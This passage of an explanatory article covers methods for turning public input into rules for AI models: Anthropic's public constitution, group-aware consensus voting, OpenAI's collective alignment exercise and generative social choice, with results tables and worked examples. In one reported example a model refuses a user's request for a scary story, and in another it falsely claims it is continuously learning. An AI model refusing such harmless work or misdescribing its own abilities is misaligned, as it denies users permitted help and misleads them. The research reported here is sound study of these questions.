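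The researchers did all of this rewording by hand and tried to change as little as possible, but they still dropped "immediately". Their work is therefore a useful comparison for automated systems, since a writer model could make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues published the statements and votes, so others could give a writer model the same material and compare its principles with the researchers'.

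### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares the public's 75 principles with the company's 58 and finds that roughly half the concepts overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

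Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise how often human raters preferred each model's responses. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the difference in harmlessness is small. (The paper's table labels that row "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

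The public model differed most clearly in a test of social stereotypes, where it showed less bias in all nine categories. In another test, its answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to the opinions of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, so a model can follow people's rules more closely and still give answers that match their opinions less.

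None of these tests measured whether the participants got what they wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles. The raters were not the participants, and they judged only helpfulness and harmlessness. Participants had voted on abstract rules without seeing examples of the behaviour those rules might produce, and people who agree on a principle can disagree about how to apply it.

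One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and in one of the researchers' examples, the public model refused to write a scary story that a user had asked for. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. In a second example, when asked if it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning, while the other model explained that it didn't learn from new experiences. The participants had also voted for truthfulness, but the constitution didn't specify which principle should take priority in a conflict.

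### Whose wishes survive

The group-aware consensus formula prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 150 people at the manager's company vote on rules for meeting summaries, and they fall into two groups based on how they voted.

| Statement | Group A (100 people) | Group B (50 people) | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flag missed deadlines" | 90 agree | 45 agree | 90% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
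| "Leave out the discussion" | 99 agree | 36 agree | 90% | 0.99 × 0.72 = 0.71 |
| "Record who objected to a decision" | 60 agree | 50 agree | 73% | 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 |

With the cut-off of 0.723, only the rule about deadlines passes. The rule about the discussion has just as many supporters, but too few of them are in group B. The formula gives a minority like group B something close to a veto, but group B still can't pass a rule without enough support from group A. All 50 members of group B want the summaries to record objections, and that rule fails because group A is lukewarm about it.

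Whether a statement passes also depends on the number of groups. If 85% of each group supports it, its score with two groups is 0.85², or 0.7225, which just about reaches the cut-off. With three groups and the same 85% support in each, its score would be 0.85³, or about 0.61, and it would fail.

Dropping divisive statements also leaves gaps. Two of the researchers' starting statements took opposite sides on whether the AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Neither made it into the constitution, so the model had no principle to follow on a question that divided people. In the invented company, the target model would likewise have no rule on whether to include the discussion.

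Merging affects how much weight an idea gets. Suppose five principles remain, and three of them are different wordings of the rule about deadlines. Constitutional AI draws principles at random, so that rule would guide 60% of the model's choices. If researchers merge the three, the share falls to a third. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements because participants may have repeated an idea without seeing it on the list. But people may also repeat what matters most to them. The researchers acknowledge that they gave every principle equal weight, although some were probably more important to people. They also left some repetition in the list. One principle is to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible", and another is to choose one that is "reliable, honest, and close to the truth".

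### OpenAI's automated proposals

OpenAI has tested having a model turn people's feedback into rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI therefore had people's reasons as well as their choices, whereas Findeis and colleagues inferred constitutions from a group's pairwise choices alone.

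A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes.

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranking model closer to the participants' rankings.
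- In the other version, a researcher read the feedback and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported each one, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read feedback from a much larger group this closely.

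A proposal can pass the automated check by having the right effect on one particular model, a weakness that prompt optimizers share. OpenAI warns that the results can depend on which model does the ranking. That model's earlier training also included human preference data, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

OpenAI's staff revised the proposals by hand during an internal review, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered what the participants' rankings couldn't show, such as whether a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation. OpenAI didn't show the participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

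The exercise focused on preferences that most of the crowd shared. For a later dataset, CoVal, OpenAI collected criteria that people wrote for specific prompts, to learn which values lie behind their disagreements.

### Statements that nobody submitted

A model can also write new statements instead of choosing from the ones people submit. At the manager's company, both groups might accept summaries that start with the decisions and put the discussion in an appendix, even if nobody had suggested that format.

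*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. The statements may contradict each other. In an August 2024 study, 100 US residents described their views on abortion policy at length and rated five example statements. The method then produced five new statements.

1. A program finds people with similar views, and GPT-4o writes a statement for each of several such groups.
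2. GPT-4o predicts how every remaining participant would rate each statement, from 0 to 6. The method picks the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best.
3. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the rest.

Fish and colleagues prove that this method guarantees representation to large enough groups if the predictions are perfect and the statements are perfectly written. When *n* people share *k* statements, no group of at least *n*/*k* people will all rate their assigned statement below ϑ if they would all rate the same missing statement at least ϑ. At the manager's company, with three statements for 150 people, a group of 50 would be large enough. Group B could therefore get a statement about recording objections, which it didn't get under group-aware consensus. But if five statements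 describe a population's views and contradict each other, they can't all serve as rules for one model.

GPT-4o's predictions were good but not perfect. They missed participants' actual ratings of the example statements by 0.93 points on average.

Fish and colleagues had 100 new people rate the statements, which the 100 original participants never saw. They then matched 20 of the new people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the original answers and wrote five statements in one go, the figure was 78, so the more elaborate method added only a little. The test shows that the statements suited people like the participants, but it would not show whether a participant's unusual exception had been lost.

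In a follow-up whose main title is also *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) added a word limit and divided the words among views in proportion to their support. If nine people in ten hold one view, it gets nine tenths of the text. They tested this on drug reviews and on a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The method's statements averaged 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 for statements GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. GPT-4o, rather than people, gave these ratings, using a different prompt from the one that had guided the method.

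They also worked out how much errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β levels and the writer model can misjudge a statement's appeal by δ levels, a group may fall short by up to 2β + δ levels without violating the guarantee. An error of one level in each would allow a shortfall of three levels, which is a lot on a six-level scale.

Other systems produce a single summary, and the prompt may determine whose view prevails. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prompts the model to write one consensus view while "respecting the decision of the majority". Under that instruction, group A's view on the discussion would prevail at the manager's company.

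Summaries can also underrepresent minorities without such an instruction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 opinions about tariffs. The summaries represented people less well if they thought their opinion differed from most Americans', with a gap of up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an open-ended question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02. These scores came from a small model trained on human ratings and correlated only moderately with people's own (about 0.48), so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The human raters had each written down their own opinion before judging a summary, but the summaries were of other people's opinions.

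For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose going back to the participants for a vote on both the model's statements and the ones the participants had written. The model's list would be rejected if the votes on any participant's statement revealed a large group that the list had ignored. This would happen if all 50 members of group B rated "Record who objected to a decision" highly and their assigned statements poorly.
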